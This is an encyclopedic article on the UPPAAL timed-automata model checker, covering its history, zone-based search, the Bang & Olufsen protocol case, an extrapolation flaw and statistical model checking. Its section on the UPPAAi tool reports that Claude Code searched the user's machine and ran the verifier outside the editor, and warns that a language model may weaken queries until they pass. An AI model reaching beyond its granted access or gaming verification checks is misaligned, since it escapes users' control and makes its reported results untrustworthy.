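# Kim Guldstrand Larsen and the UPPAAL model checker

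## Who built UPPAAL, and what a timed automaton is

UPPAAL is a software tool for checking systems whose correctness depends on time, such as communication protocols and the controllers in cars and pacemakers. The user draws a model of the system and writes down a property that the system should have. The tool then automatically searches the model's possible behaviours and reports whether the property holds, a method called *model checking*. Two research groups, at Uppsala University in Sweden and Aalborg University in Denmark, released the first version in 1995, and the tool's name combines the names of the two cities. Kim Guldstrand Larsen has led the work at Aalborg from the start.

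### Larsen and the origins of the tool

Larsen, born in 1957, came to UPPAAL from concurrency theory, the mathematical study of processes that run at the same time and communicate. He took his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1986 under Robin Milner. In Milner's calculus CCS, two processes communicate by a handshake, in which one sends on a named channel at the same moment as the other receives. Processes in UPPAAL models still communicate this way.

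Much of concurrency theory concerns when two processes count as behaving alike. Under one standard definition, bisimulation, each process must be able to match every step of the other, and they must still be able to do so after each matched step. In *Bisimulation through probabilistic testing* (1991), Larsen and Arne Skou, a colleague at Aalborg, proved that a tester who can repeatedly run processes that behave randomly can distinguish any two that are not bisimilar, with a probability as close to one as the tester likes. Larsen became a full professor in 1993, according to Aalborg University's biography of him, and was a visiting professor at Uppsala in 1995.

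None of that early work involved clocks. Rajeev Alur and David Dill added them in their 1990 theory of timed automata, and together with Costas Courcoubetis they showed that a computer can decide properties of such models even though time is continuous. At Aalborg, Godskesen, Larsen and Skou extended an existing verifier to produce diagnostic information when a check failed (*Automatic Verification of Real-Timed Systems Using EPSILON*, 1994). At Uppsala, Yi, Pettersson and Daniels presented a program that solves constraints on a process's clocks to decide whether the process can reach an undesired state (*Automatic Verification of Real-Time Communicating Systems by Constraint-Solving*, 1994). The blog post *CAV Award 2013* (2013) traces UPPAAL back to this Uppsala program.

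A small team built the joint tool. It had been in development for two years when Bengtsson, Larsen and colleagues (1996) described it in *UPPAAL in 1995*. Four of the five people who wrote that paper worked at Uppsala: Johan Bengtsson, Fredrik Larsson, Paul Pettersson and Wang Yi. Bengtsson and Larsson also wrote a joint master's thesis on the tool in 1996. In *Compositional and Symbolic Model-Checking of Real-Time Systems*, Larsen (1996) addressed the *state-space explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of states as a model gains components, and offered his techniques as a foundation for UPPAAL. According to an Aalborg University lecture slide, *Audio & Video Components (cont.) Philips Protocol*, HyTech, a tool for a broader class of models, took seven hours to prove a Philips audio protocol correct in 1995, while UPPAAL took eight seconds.

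### Timed automata

A *timed automaton* is a finite state machine with real-valued clocks. It has a finite set of *locations* connected by edges. The clocks start at zero and all advance at the same rate. An edge may carry a *guard*, a condition that must hold before the system can take the edge, and a *reset*, which sets a clock to zero or another fixed whole number. A location may carry an *invariant*, which limits how long the system may stay there. Guards and invariants on clocks compare a clock, or the difference between two clocks, with a whole number. Because a guard permits a move but doesn't force it, the system may stay forever in a location that has no invariant.

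Real systems have several parts, so a UPPAAL model is usually a network of automata. An edge labelled `a!` in one automaton and an edge labelled `a?` in another can only be taken together, over channel `a`. A state of the network consists of the location of every automaton and the value of every clock and integer variable. The state changes when time passes or when the network takes an edge (or a matching pair of edges). Time raises every clock by the same amount and can pass only while all the invariants hold. Taking an edge is instantaneous.

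*UPPAAL in a nutshell* (Larsen, Pettersson and Yi, 1997) illustrates this notation with a LEGO machine that sorts red boxes from black ones. A belt carries each box from position 0 to 99, and a sensor reads its colour somewhere between positions 9 and 18. If the box is red, a controller pauses and then triggers a piston. The piston stays ready for one time unit and can push the box off the belt only between positions 81 and 90.

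The model has four automata: the box, the controller, the piston and an observer. The observer, which plays no part in the sorting, starts in a location called `happy` and moves to `sad` if a red box reaches the end of the belt. The box has a clock, `pos`, which also gives its position because the belt moves one position per time unit. When the sensor detects red, the box and the controller synchronise, and the controller sets its own clock `x` to zero and enters a location called `wait`. An invariant allows it to stay there only until `x = 63`, and a guard prevents it from leaving any earlier, so it leaves after exactly 63 time units.

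That number is wrong. If the sensor reads a box at position 9, the box has reached only position 72 when the piston fires, and position 73 when the piston returns to rest. The box then travels on to the end of the belt. UPPAAL found this *run* (one complete possible behaviour of the model) and printed it step by step. The corrected model has 72 instead of 63 in both the invariant and the guard. The piston now fires when the box is between 9 + 72 = 81 and 18 + 72 = 90, which is the piston's range, and UPPAAL verified the corrected model.

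UPPAAL handles whole sets of clock values, called *zones*, in a single step. A clock can take infinitely many values between 0 and 1, so checking states one at a time would never finish.

### What a user can ask

The user states a property as a query. In the table, `p` and `q` stand for conditions on a state, such as "the observer is in `sad`" or "`x` is at most 5".

| Query | Kind | It holds when |
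|---|---|---|
| `E<> p` | reachability | some run reaches a state where `p` is true |
| `A[] p` | safety | `p` is true in every state the model can reach |
| `E[] p` | safety, weaker form | some run keeps `p` true throughout |
| `A<> p` | liveness | every run reaches a state where `p` is true |
| `p --> q` | liveness ("leads to") | whenever `p` becomes true, `q` is true then or later |

For the box sorter, the safety query is `A[] not Observer.sad`. It is the negation of the reachability query `E<> Observer.sad`, so one search answers both, and a run that reaches `sad` is a counterexample to the safety query.

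The version of UPPAAL that Larsen and colleagues described in 1997 accepted only `E<>` and `A[]` queries; the liveness queries came later. Plain liveness queries don't set a deadline, though, and an engineer generally wants the airbag to open within some number of milliseconds, not just eventually. For deadlines, the 1997 guide describes a test automaton much like the box sorter's observer. The user adds this automaton to the model, where it moves to a location called `bad` if the deadline is missed, and then checks whether `bad` is unreachable.

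### The Bang & Olufsen protocol

A careful reader could find the LEGO machine's error by hand. In 1996 the Aalborg researchers agreed with Bang & Olufsen, the Danish maker of audio and video equipment, to study a protocol fault that nobody had been able to explain. *Formal Modeling and Analysis of an Audio/Video Protocol* (Havelund, Skou and colleagues, 1997), co-written by Larsen and a Bang & Olufsen engineer, Kristian Lund, gives the full account. The protocol ran to about 2,800 lines of assembler code. The company had used it in products for more than a decade, and it occasionally lost a message. Ordinary testing had not located the cause, and the company planned a new version in which the fault would be fatal.

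The protocol lets televisions, video recorders and loudspeakers share a single line, the bus. A component sends 0s and 1s as voltages, and if two components send at once, a 0 overrides a 1. A sender can therefore detect a collision by reading the bus and finding a 0 where it sent a 1. It then jams the bus with a long 0 so that the other sender can detect the collision too, and both try again later.

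The researchers modelled this as nine timed automata. One represents the bus. Each of two senders, A and B, has four more: the sender proper, its collision detector, a generator for the contents of its messages, and an observer that records whether anything has overwritten them. The model has no receivers, because they did not bear on the fault. It took three months and five major versions before the company accepted the model as a fair picture of its code. The main query was:

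`A[] (A_eof == 1 imply (A_diff == 0 and B_res == 0))`

The query checked whether, every time A finished sending a message, the message was intact and B had not detected a collision. A matching query covered B.

UPPAAL rejected the property after about six minutes on a workstation of the time and produced a counterexample of 1,998 steps, the shortest in the model. In that run, B starts 40 microseconds after A, which is also the delay between a sender's reading of the bus and its next output. B can then read the bus just before A's signal changes, so the two transmit the same symbols almost in step and neither detects the other. A's message has 15 data symbols and B's has 16, so as A starts its closing symbol, B finally reads a 0 that it did not send and jams the bus. But A has already made its final collision check, which the protocol placed early in the closing symbol, so A never resends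 the lost message.

The checks had stopped early because a collision near the end of a message may leave it readable, and if the sender then repeated "one channel forward", the television would move two channels. The researchers moved the final check to 781 microseconds before the 0 that ends the message, so the sender goes without collision detection only during that last 0. They also switched off the observer for the same period. UPPAAL then verified the corrected model in 30 minutes.

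The evidence for the fault is stronger than the evidence for the fix. The counterexample gave a particular sequence of events, which the team used to provoke the fault in Bang & Olufsen's laboratory, confirming that it was real. The proof of the fix covers only a reduced model, in which each sender transmits one message and A's message contains only the shortest data symbol. Havelund and colleagues said that such a proof does not guarantee that the full protocol is correct. They described model checking as a form of debugging that covers "all execution paths in a limited world", whereas testing covers some paths in the complete one.

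### Variants, upkeep and version 5.0

Later applications needed more than yes-or-no answers, so the developers built variants of UPPAAL. *Synthesis of Safe and Optimal Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Larsen, 2022) lists the original tool in 1995, Cora in 2001, Tron in 2004 and Tiga in 2005. Cora adds a running cost to the model and looks for the lowest-cost way to reach a goal. Tron tests real embedded software against a model while the software runs. Tiga treats the model as a game between a controller and its environment, and computes a strategy for the controller.

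All of these variants share code, which is hard for a university to maintain. In *Developing Uppaal over 15 years*, Behrmann, David and colleagues explain that students write most of such software and then leave, and that maintenance earns less academic credit than theory. They credit UPPAAL's survival to a few doctoral students who stayed long enough to give it a durable design. Its search engine is a chain of exchangeable parts, and each new variant replaces only some of them. Behrmann, David and colleagues also thank Bengtsson and Larsson as "early pioneers" and admit to some luck in having started at the right time.

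This work made UPPAAL much faster. In the developers' measurements on one computer, version 3.4.6 took 4,706 seconds to check a standard benchmark, Fischer's protocol for preventing seven processes from using a shared resource at the same time. Version 4.0.11 took 0.4 seconds. According to the same account, the engine had grown past 200,000 lines of C++, and nobody had formally verified it because verification methods were not adequate for the task. UPPAAL's proofs therefore depend on software checked by regression tests. The developers rerun a set of examples with known answers before each release, and add a new example whenever someone finds a bug.

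In July 2011 the team added UPPAAL SMC, an engine for statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from random runs. UPPAAL's *Changelog* lists it under version 4.1.4. On 17 July 2013, the Computer-Aided Verification conference gave its annual award to Larsen, Pettersson and Wang Yi. The citation in the announcement by CAV (2013) calls UPPAAL "the foremost tool suite" for analysing and verifying real-time systems automatically. The announcement credits the team with improving the speed and reach of the basic search through new data structures and abstractions, and with extending the tool to testing, costs and the construction of controllers. It names Tron, Cora and Tiga as examples of these extensions but does not mention SMC. As evidence of influence, it lists more than 100,000 downloads, thousands of citations and industrial studies beginning with the Bang & Olufsen protocol.

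Stratego, the last variant on Larsen's timeline, dates from 2014 and uses machine learning to improve a controller's strategy. By then a user might need several separate programs for a single project. UPPAAL 5.0, released on 21 June 2023, combined most of them. Cora and Tron are not on UPPAAL's feature list, whose four main entries are the original model checker, Tiga, SMC and Stratego.

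## Building a model and proving a timing property

To prove a safety property, UPPAAL has to cover every state that the model can reach, even though the clocks can take infinitely many values. Alur and Dill originally solved this by grouping clock values into *regions*. Two settings of the clocks are in the same region if their whole-number parts match and their fractional parts come in the same order. A clock's exact value no longer matters once it exceeds the largest number the model compares it with, so there are finitely many regions, but their number grows exponentially with the number of clocks. In *Timed Automata*, Bengtsson and Yi count 60 regions per location for two clocks whose largest constants are 3 and 2.

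UPPAAL works with zones instead. A zone is the set of all clock values that satisfy a list of constraints such as `x ≤ 2` or `y − x ≥ 1`, and a single zone can cover many regions. For a light switch with three locations and one clock, Bengtsson and Yi need 8 states with zones and more than 50 with regions. Checking can still be slow in the worst case. Bouyer and Laroussinie explain in *Model checking timed automata* that deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a given location is PSPACE-complete, and that no known algorithm for such problems is fast on every input.

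### A zone worked out by hand

An example automaton has two locations, A and B, and two clocks, `x` and `y`, which both start at 0. Both locations have the invariant `x ≤ 2`. An edge from A to B has the guard `x ≥ 1` and resets `x`. Nothing resets `y`, so it measures total time. How large can `y` become while the automaton is in B?

1. Time passes in A. Both clocks rise together until the invariant stops them, so `x = y` and `0 ≤ x ≤ 2`.
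2. The automaton takes the edge. The guard leaves only the values with `1 ≤ x ≤ 2`, and since the clocks are equal, `1 ≤ y ≤ 2` as well.
3. The edge resets `x`. Now `x = 0` and `1 ≤ y ≤ 2`, so `y − x` lies between 1 and 2.
4. Time passes in B. The clocks rise at the same rate, so their difference stays between 1 and 2, but neither clock has an upper limit yet.
5. B's invariant cuts the zone down to `0 ≤ x ≤ 2` and `1 ≤ y − x ≤ 2`.

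Since `y` equals `x` plus the difference, `y` is at most 2 + 2 = 4. A run that waits two time units in each location reaches that limit. If UPPAAL kept only a separate range for each clock, without the constraint on the difference, step 4 would remove the upper limit on `y`, and B's invariant, which constrains only `x`, would not restore it.

### How UPPAAL stores a zone

UPPAAL stores a zone as a *difference bound matrix*. The matrix has a row and a column for each clock, and one more of each for an imaginary clock that always reads 0. Each entry is an upper bound on the row's clock minus the column's clock, together with a mark for whether the bound is strict. A lower bound such as `y ≥ 1` becomes `0 − y ≤ −1`. The final zone in B looks like this:

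| | 0 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **x** | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **y** | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The 4 comes from adding `y − x ≤ 2` and `x − 0 ≤ 2`, and was not itself listed in step 5. Many lists of constraints can describe the same zone, so UPPAAL tightens every entry as far as the others allow, which gives each zone a unique *canonical form*. The calculation is the same as finding the shortest routes between towns on a map, with clocks as the towns and bounds as the distances. The standard algorithm tries a detour through every clock for every pair of clocks, so its running time grows with the cube of the number of clocks. After adding a single constraint to a zone already in canonical form, UPPAAL can use a faster update whose running time grows only with the square of that number.

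The canonical form makes the other checks simple. One zone lies inside another exactly when each of its entries is at most the corresponding entry of the other. To check whether `y` can exceed 4 in B, UPPAAL adds the constraint `0 − y < −4` to the entry `y − 0 ≤ 4`. The sum is `0 < 0`, which is impossible, so `y` cannot exceed 4 in B.

### The search

UPPAAL keeps a waiting list of states to explore and a store of those it has explored. Each state consists of the automata's locations, the values of the integer variables and a zone. UPPAAL takes a state from the waiting list and, for every edge or matching pair of edges that the guards permit, repeats the steps of the example: it applies the guard and the resets, lets time pass and intersects the result with the new invariant. It then *extrapolates* the zone, discarding detail about clock values too large to matter. If the new zone lies inside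 one it already has for the same locations and variable values, UPPAAL drops it. Otherwise it checks the new state against the query and adds it to the waiting list. The search stops when it finds a state that settles the query or when the waiting list is empty.

Without extrapolation, some searches would never end. Bengtsson and Yi give an automaton that resets `x` every 10 time units while `y` runs on. The difference `y − x` is 10 after one round, then 20, then 30, and each round produces a zone that lies inside none of the others. The automaton compares `y` only with 20, to decide when it may leave the loop, so extrapolation replaces "exactly 30" with "more than 20". The next round's zone lies inside this one, and the search stops after four zones for that location.

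UPPAAL has to keep the zones it has explored in memory, which limits the size of the models it can handle. It can save space by leaving out any constraint that follows from a zone's other constraints.

### Testing a model by breaking it

In Fischer's protocol, the processes that compete for a shared resource communicate only through a variable, `id`, which is 0 when no process has claimed the resource. In the version that Behrmann, David and Larsen (2006), in *A Tutorial on Uppaal 4.0*, present, each process has its own clock `x`, and a constant `k` is set to 2:

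- When `id` is 0, a process may enter a location called `req`, and it resets `x`.
- The invariant of `req` is `x ≤ k`. Within 2 time units the process must therefore write its own number into `id`, reset `x` again and move to `wait`.
- From `wait` it may enter the critical section, `cs`, once `x > k`, provided that `id` still holds its number. It sets `id` back to 0 when it leaves.

Once a process has written its number to `id`, `id` is no longer 0, so no other process can enter `req`. Any process already in `req` must write its own number within 2 time units. If a process waits longer than that and `id` still holds its number, it was the last to write, and no other process can overwrite it.

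For four processes, the mutual exclusion query is `A[] P1.cs + P2.cs + P3.cs + P4.cs <= 1`, in which each true term counts as 1. UPPAAL verifies this query and also verifies that the model has no deadlock, a state from which no process can ever move again. The query `P1.req --> P1.cs` fails, however, because `wait` has no invariant and a process may stay there forever. Giving `wait` the invariant `x ≤ 2*k` doesn't help. A process that has lost the race can reach its limit of 4 when the winner's clock reads exactly 2. The winner needs more than 2 to enter, but the loser's invariant stops time from passing, so the model is stuck.

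A verified property means little if it would also hold for a faulty model. Modellers therefore introduce a fault on purpose and check that UPPAAL reports a violation. *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a newcomer to model checking did this to a six-process version of the protocol, with help from Anthropic's language model Claude.

One change replaced `x > k` with `x ≥ k`, and UPPAAL found a violation of mutual exclusion in 0.007 seconds, with a six-step counterexample. In one such run, processes 1 and 2 both enter `req` at time 0, and process 1 immediately writes its number to `id`. At exactly time 2, process 1 finds its own number in `id` and enters `cs`. Process 2 can still write its number at that instant, and then does. Two time units later, it finds its own number in `id` and enters `cs` too. A random simulation would rarely hit the exact instant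 when process 1 can enter `cs` and process 2 can still write.

Another change removed the invariant from `req`. Claude predicted that this would break mutual exclusion, but UPPAAL showed that exclusion still held, because the edge from `req` to `wait` has its own guard, `x ≤ k`, which blocks late writes. But the model could now deadlock, again in six steps, because all six processes can enter `req` and stay beyond the limit, after which none can leave.

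The choice of queries also affects which errors the checker finds. The tutorial by Behrmann and colleagues also models trains that queue for a bridge. If the modeller mistakenly makes the controller read the second place in the queue instead of the first, no trains collide, the queue never overflows and there is no deadlock, so all the reachability and safety queries still hold. Only the liveness queries fail, because the train at the head of the queue may never cross.

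### How large a model UPPAAL can check

In their account of the tool's development, Behrmann and colleagues timed successive versions of UPPAAL on one computer with 1 GB of memory. The table gives the times in seconds for Fischer's protocol and for CSMA, a protocol for sharing a network, with different numbers of components. A dash means they stopped the run after two hours or when it reached 900 MB of memory.

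| Version | Fischer 5 | Fischer 7 | Fischer 12 | CSMA 7 | CSMA 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0.39 | 4.2 | – | – | – | – |
| 3.2.12 | 1.6 | – | – | 417 | – |
| 3.3.25 | 1.1 | – | – | 198 | – |
| 3.4.6 | 0.3 | 4,706 | – | 40.7 | – |
| 4.0.11 | under 0.1 | 0.4 | 418 | 0.2 | 33.8 |
| 4.1.2 | under 0.1 | 0.3 | 341 | 0.2 | 41.9 |

The computer stayed the same, so the gains come from the software. The biggest gain came with version 4.0, which introduced new abstraction techniques, although the table doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes. The state-space explosion remains. In version 4.0.11, checking Fischer's protocol takes about a thousand times longer with 12 processes than with 7.

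These runs did not use *symmetry reduction*, which version 4.0 also introduced. If the processes are interchangeable, a state in which process 1 waits and process 2 is idle is equivalent to the reverse, and UPPAAL needs to explore only one of them. The modeller has to write the model so that nothing in it depends on the order of the processes.

### A flaw in extrapolation

Extrapolation gave wrong answers for some models. Bouyer found this while trying to write a complete proof that the standard search was correct, and reported it in *Timed Automata May Cause Some Troubles* (2002) and in a 2003 conference paper. The earlier proofs she examined were incomplete or did not match what the tools computed.

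Extrapolation can give wrong answers when a guard compares two clocks, as in `x − y < 2`. It also discards large bounds on the differences between clocks, and one of those bounds may make a later guard impossible to satisfy. Bouyer's counterexample has four clocks and a loop. After α rounds of the loop, `x3 − x1` and `x4 − x2` both equal 2α + 5, so `x2 − x1` always equals `x4 − x3`. The edge to the `Error` location requires `x2 − x1` to be above 2 and `x4 − x3` to be below 2, so no run can take it. Once 2α + 5 exceeds the extrapolation constant, the search loses the exact values, and with them the link between the two differences, and wrongly reports that `Error` is reachable. A larger constant only delays the mistake by some rounds, and Bouyer concluded that no extrapolation of this kind can be correct for all timed automata.

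Proofs of safety remained valid despite the error, because extrapolation only enlarges zones. If the search cannot reach a bad state even in the enlarged zones, the model cannot reach it either. But a reported violation could be false, as could a "yes" to a reachability query used as a sanity check. Bouyer also proved that extrapolation is correct for models without guards on clock differences. Most of the published case studies had no such guards, which helps to explain why nobody had noticed the flaw.

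In the repair that Bengtsson and Yi describe, the search first splits the zone along every difference constraint in the model, so that each piece lies entirely on one side of each constraint. It then extrapolates the pieces separately and removes any part that has crossed a constraint. The search still terminates, but a single zone may become many. Bengtsson and Yi include this step in the algorithm they present as the core of UPPAAL's engine.

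Another option is to rewrite the model without difference constraints, but Bouyer and Laroussinie note that removing each one doubles the size of the automaton. In *Diagonal Constraints in Timed Automata*, Bouyer, Laroussinie and Reynier (2005) suggest running the usual search first. If it produces a false counterexample, they analyse it and refine the model.

The flaw was in the algorithm, so a program that implemented the algorithm correctly would still have had it. The developers' regression tests guard against programming errors, but they catch only the errors that their examples trigger. When a change breaks something that used to work, the developers search back through the revisions, halving the range each time, to find the change responsible. They also use standard tools that detect memory errors and measure how much of the code the tests exercise.

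### Models written by a language model

Building a suitable model and choosing the right queries take expertise, and UPPAAi, released in October 2026, lets a language model do much of this work. It gives the language model functions for reading and editing a UPPAAL model, adding queries, starting the verifier and reading the results. The user can chat with the language model inside UPPAAL or connect an external program such as Claude Code. Dolog and colleagues write that "the LLM proposes, explains and orchestrates, but UPPAAL verifies". They accept a claim about correctness only if UPPAAL's analysis supports it.

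They tried the system on seven cases, all with Claude. One was a box sorter much like the LEGO machine, except that the piston removes the black boxes and the red ones travel on to the end. When the sensor detects a black box at position 9, the controller resets a clock. When the clock reaches 75, the box is at position 84, within the piston's range, and the piston fires. The user asked whether the machine sorted every box correctly.

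It did not, because boxes can be as little as 10 positions apart. A second black box can therefore reset the clock long before the first reaches the piston, and the first then travels on to the end. UPPAAL confirmed that this could happen.

Claude used two more queries to narrow down the cause. The first black box could not reach the end while the second was still waiting to start, but it could reach the end in a run where the piston removed the second. Claude then gave each black box its own timer, and UPPAAL verified the new model for three black and three red boxes. The same queries failed when the model went back to a single timer, which showed that they could detect the fault.

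The query "every box is eventually sorted" fails simply because the model is allowed to sit idle. The final version of the main query therefore required every box to be in the right place whenever the model came to a complete stop. A model that never stopped would satisfy this automatically, so the session also included a check that the intended final state was reachable.

With five black boxes, the verification ran out of time. Claude rewrote the model so that UPPAAL could use symmetry reduction, and the check then took about 3 seconds. The largest version had eight black boxes, three red ones and eight timers, and UPPAAL verified it after storing 69,745 states. Claude used eight timers because no more than eight boxes fit on the belt, a justification that Dolog and colleagues class as an argument, not a proof. The whole session took 17 minutes and four prompts. The paper is inconsistent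 about how Claude found the original fault. The session report contains no request for a counterexample trace, but according to the evaluation, Claude explained the fault from one.

Dolog and colleagues warn above all that a verified model may be the wrong model. A language model can choose a bad abstraction, write a property that holds trivially or weaken a query until it passes. In many other systems that combine language models with verifiers, a person supplies the specification and the verifier checks the language model's work against it. In UPPAAi the language model may write the specification too, so UPPAAL's verdict is only as reliable as a model that nobody has yet compared with the real system. To address this, Dolog and colleagues keep every change visible in the editor, where the user can inspect or reverse it, and trust a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken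 version of the model. They think an expert in the real system should judge whether the model matches it.

They also point to the security risk that an external program can access the rest of the user's computer. In a case about network schedules, Claude Code searched the machine for UPPAAL's command-line verifier and ran it outside the editor. The chat inside UPPAAL avoids this risk because it gives the language model access only to UPPAAL's own functions.

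Dolog and colleagues are enthusiastic about the results. In one session, Claude found and fixed two bugs in a model of cars changing lanes that the researchers had repeatedly failed to repair. But each of the seven cases is a single session with one language model, and the people who assessed the sessions had built the tool. They call their conclusions "our judgements rather than measurements", and they plan to repeat the sessions, try other language models and involve more users.

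## Estimating probabilities by simulation with UPPAAL SMC

Exhaustive search with zones has limits that faster software can't remove. Some models are too large. Others need clocks that run at different rates, such as one that tracks a radio's energy use and rises faster when the radio is on than when it is in sleep mode. Once such clocks can appear freely in guards and invariants, reachability becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every model. Sometimes the engineer wants to know how likely something is, not whether it can happen. A wireless network in which messages could collide forever may still be good enough if that is very unlikely.

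David, Larsen and colleagues introduced UPPAAL SMC in *Time for Statistical Model Checking of real-time systems*. It uses *statistical model checking* (SMC) for these cases. It generates random runs of the model, checks the property on each one and uses the results to draw statistical conclusions about the whole model. It doesn't have to store the states it has visited, so it avoids the state-space explosion. But its answers come with a margin of error and a stated confidence, and in most queries the user must specify when a run ends. For example, David and colleagues used the query `Pr[energy<=4000](<> time>=70000)` to estimate the probability that a Bluetooth device can run for 70,000 time units on 4,000 units of energy. They estimated that it was between 0.949 and 1.

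### Where the probabilities come from

A timed automaton specifies what may happen and when, but not how likely it is. To simulate one, UPPAAL needs a *stochastic semantics*, which is a set of rules that assign probabilities to the delays and choices the automaton leaves open. *Stochastic Semantics and Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2011) defines one based on races between the components of a model.

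If a location has an invariant, UPPAAL draws the delay uniformly between the earliest time the guard allows and the latest time the invariant allows. If the location has no invariant, the wait could last forever, so UPPAAL draws the delay from an exponential distribution with a rate the modeller supplies. If several edges are enabled when the delay ends, UPPAAL picks one at random. The modeller can also give weights to the branches of an edge.

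These rules add detail to the standard model without contradicting it. Suppose an automaton takes three steps and each lasts between 2 and 4 time units. Exhaustive search shows that it finishes between times 6 and 12. Under the stochastic semantics, most runs finish near time 9, and only about 2% finish by time 7.

In a network, every component draws its own delay, and the component with the shortest delay moves first. Suppose A draws uniformly from 0 to 1 and B uniformly from 0 to 2. Half the time, B draws more than 1, so A moves first. The other half of the time, both delays are uniform between 0 and 1, so each component is equally likely to move first. The probability that A moves first is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

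The race works only if no component can block another. UPPAAL SMC therefore replaces the handshakes of ordinary UPPAAL models with broadcast channels, on which a sender never waits for a receiver. The modeller can usually convert a handshake by having the sender check a variable that records whether the receiver is ready. The conversion fails if an invariant forces the receiver to leave its location but the receiver can leave only on the sender's signal.

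*UPPAAL-SMC* (Bulychev, David and colleagues, 2012) uses the Hammer Game to show what probabilities add to best and worst times. Two players, Axel and Alex, must each drive in three nails, but they share one hammer, so the slower player waits while the faster one uses it. Axel starts fast and tires, while Alex does roughly the opposite. Both have a best possible time of 59 seconds and a worst of 150, so these limits don't show who is more likely to win. With uniformly distributed delays, Axel wins 59% of the games and Alex 41%. With a limit of 52 energy units, Alex becomes more likely to win. Bulychev and colleagues say the same of a 50-second time limit, but this seems inconsistent with a best time of 59 seconds.

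### Estimating, testing and comparing

UPPAAL SMC can estimate a probability, test whether it reaches a threshold, or compare two probabilities. In *Uppaal SMC Tutorial* (2015), David, Larsen and colleagues illustrate all three with another model of trains queuing for a bridge, in which higher-numbered trains arrive more often. The table gives the number of runs for each query at 95% confidence, with a range where they repeated the query five times.

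| Question | Query | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is train 0 to reach the bridge within 100 time units? | `Pr[<=100](<> Train(0).Cross)` | 383 |
| Is that probability at least 0.2? | `Pr[<=100](<> Train(0).Cross) >= 0.2` | 49–67 |
| Is train 5 at least as likely to reach it as train 0? | `Pr[<=100](<> Train(5).Cross) >= Pr[<=100](<> Train(0).Cross)` | 108–174 |

The estimate for train 0 was an interval from 0.502 to 0.602. A confidence of 95% means that if the user repeated the procedure many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability.

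For the threshold question, UPPAAL uses a *sequential test* devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, which decides after every run whether to stop. The user sets the acceptable risk of each kind of wrong answer, α and β, and an *indifference region* around the threshold, within which either answer will do. Suppose the region runs from 0.19 to 0.21 and both risks are 5%. The test keeps a running total of evidence:

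- A run in which the train reaches the bridge adds ln(0.19/0.21), or about −0.100.
- A run in which it doesn't adds ln(0.81/0.79), or about +0.025.
- The test answers yes when the total falls to ln(0.05/0.95), about −2.94, and no when it rises to +2.94.

If the true probability is 0.55, the total falls by about 0.044 per run on average and reaches the limit after about 67 runs, which is close to the numbers in the table. The test takes longer when the true probability is closer to the threshold.

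The comparison query extends Wald's test and compares two probabilities without estimating either, so it can detect differences that are hard to see in separate estimates. In a model of the FireWire protocol, in which devices elect a leader, the estimated curves for a fast and a slow node almost coincided, but the comparison showed that for part of the time range the fast node was more likely to have become leader.

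### How many runs an estimate needs

For estimation, the original version of UPPAAL SMC fixed the number of runs in advance. Let ε be the margin of error and α the acceptable chance that the true probability lies outside it. By the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, the chance that the observed proportion in N independent runs is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this to at most α and solving for N gives

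N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For α = 0.05, ln(2/α) is ln 40, or about 3.689, so a margin of ±0.05 needs 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 runs. A margin of ±0.005 needs about 73,800, because ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many runs. Raising the confidence has a much smaller effect, since going from 95% to 99.9% at ±0.05 only about doubles the number, to 1,521. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the model, although each run is slower in a larger model.

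The formula has to cover the worst case, but most estimates need fewer runs. From version 4.1.15 on, UPPAAL recalculates the confidence interval after every run, using the Clopper-Pearson method, and stops once the interval is narrower than 2ε. Train 0 needed 383 runs instead of 738, and train 5, which reached the bridge in every run, needed 36.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, classify this stopping rule, the default in UPPAAL SMC 5.0.0, as unsound. The interval's width depends on the proportion observed so far, so chance results affect when the sampling stops, and the real confidence can fall below the stated level. They calculated that this happens for some true probabilities when the stated confidence is 90%. Of the ten tools they surveyed that let the user fix the margin of error, only two used a sound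 method by default.

They recommend working out the number of runs beforehand from the Clopper-Pearson worst case, in which half the runs satisfy the property. At 95% confidence and ±0.01, this takes 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 from the formula above. Their tool, Modes, can do this. They consider Wald's test sound as long as the user treats the indifference region as part of the margin of error.

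### A wireless protocol and a comparison with PRISM

LMAC is a protocol for wireless sensors that share a radio channel. The sensors divide time into slots and try to choose slots that avoid collisions. An earlier study used ordinary UPPAAL to check networks of up to five nodes exhaustively, but state-space explosion made larger ones infeasible to check. The Aalborg group removed the simplifications made for exhaustive checking and added probabilities. According to Bulychev and colleagues, collisions could still recur forever in a ring-shaped network, but the probability of the network failing to recover was 0.35%. The ring also used about 10% more energy than a chain over 1,000 time units.

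In *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking*, Bulychev, David and colleagues (2011) then tried 10,000 random layouts of ten nodes. For each, they estimated the probability of more than 42 collisions within 2,000 time units, a sign that collisions kept recurring. This took 6 hours and 50 minutes on 32 processor cores. Star-like layouts had the highest probabilities and chain-like ones the lowest. Each estimate had a margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, so as many as 500 of the 10,000 could be expected to be off by more than that. The search is better at finding suspicious layouts than at ranking them, and Bulychev and colleagues suggest studying the worst ones further.

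The group also compared UPPAAL SMC with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. They randomly generated models in which several processes each work through a list of tasks, waiting for shared resources and taking a random time over each task. PRISM's version used discrete time. For UPPAAL they wrote one version that matched PRISM's as closely as possible, another that used discrete time in UPPAAL's own style, and a third that used continuous time. They asked for the probability that all processes finish by a deadline, and whether it exceeds 40%. The table gives some of the running times in seconds.

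| Processes | Tasks each | Resource types | Query | PRISM | UPPAAL, matched | UPPAAL, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | estimate | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | estimate | 26.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | test | 16.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | test | over 300 | 35.5 | 20.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | test | over 300 | 92.2 | 59.5 |

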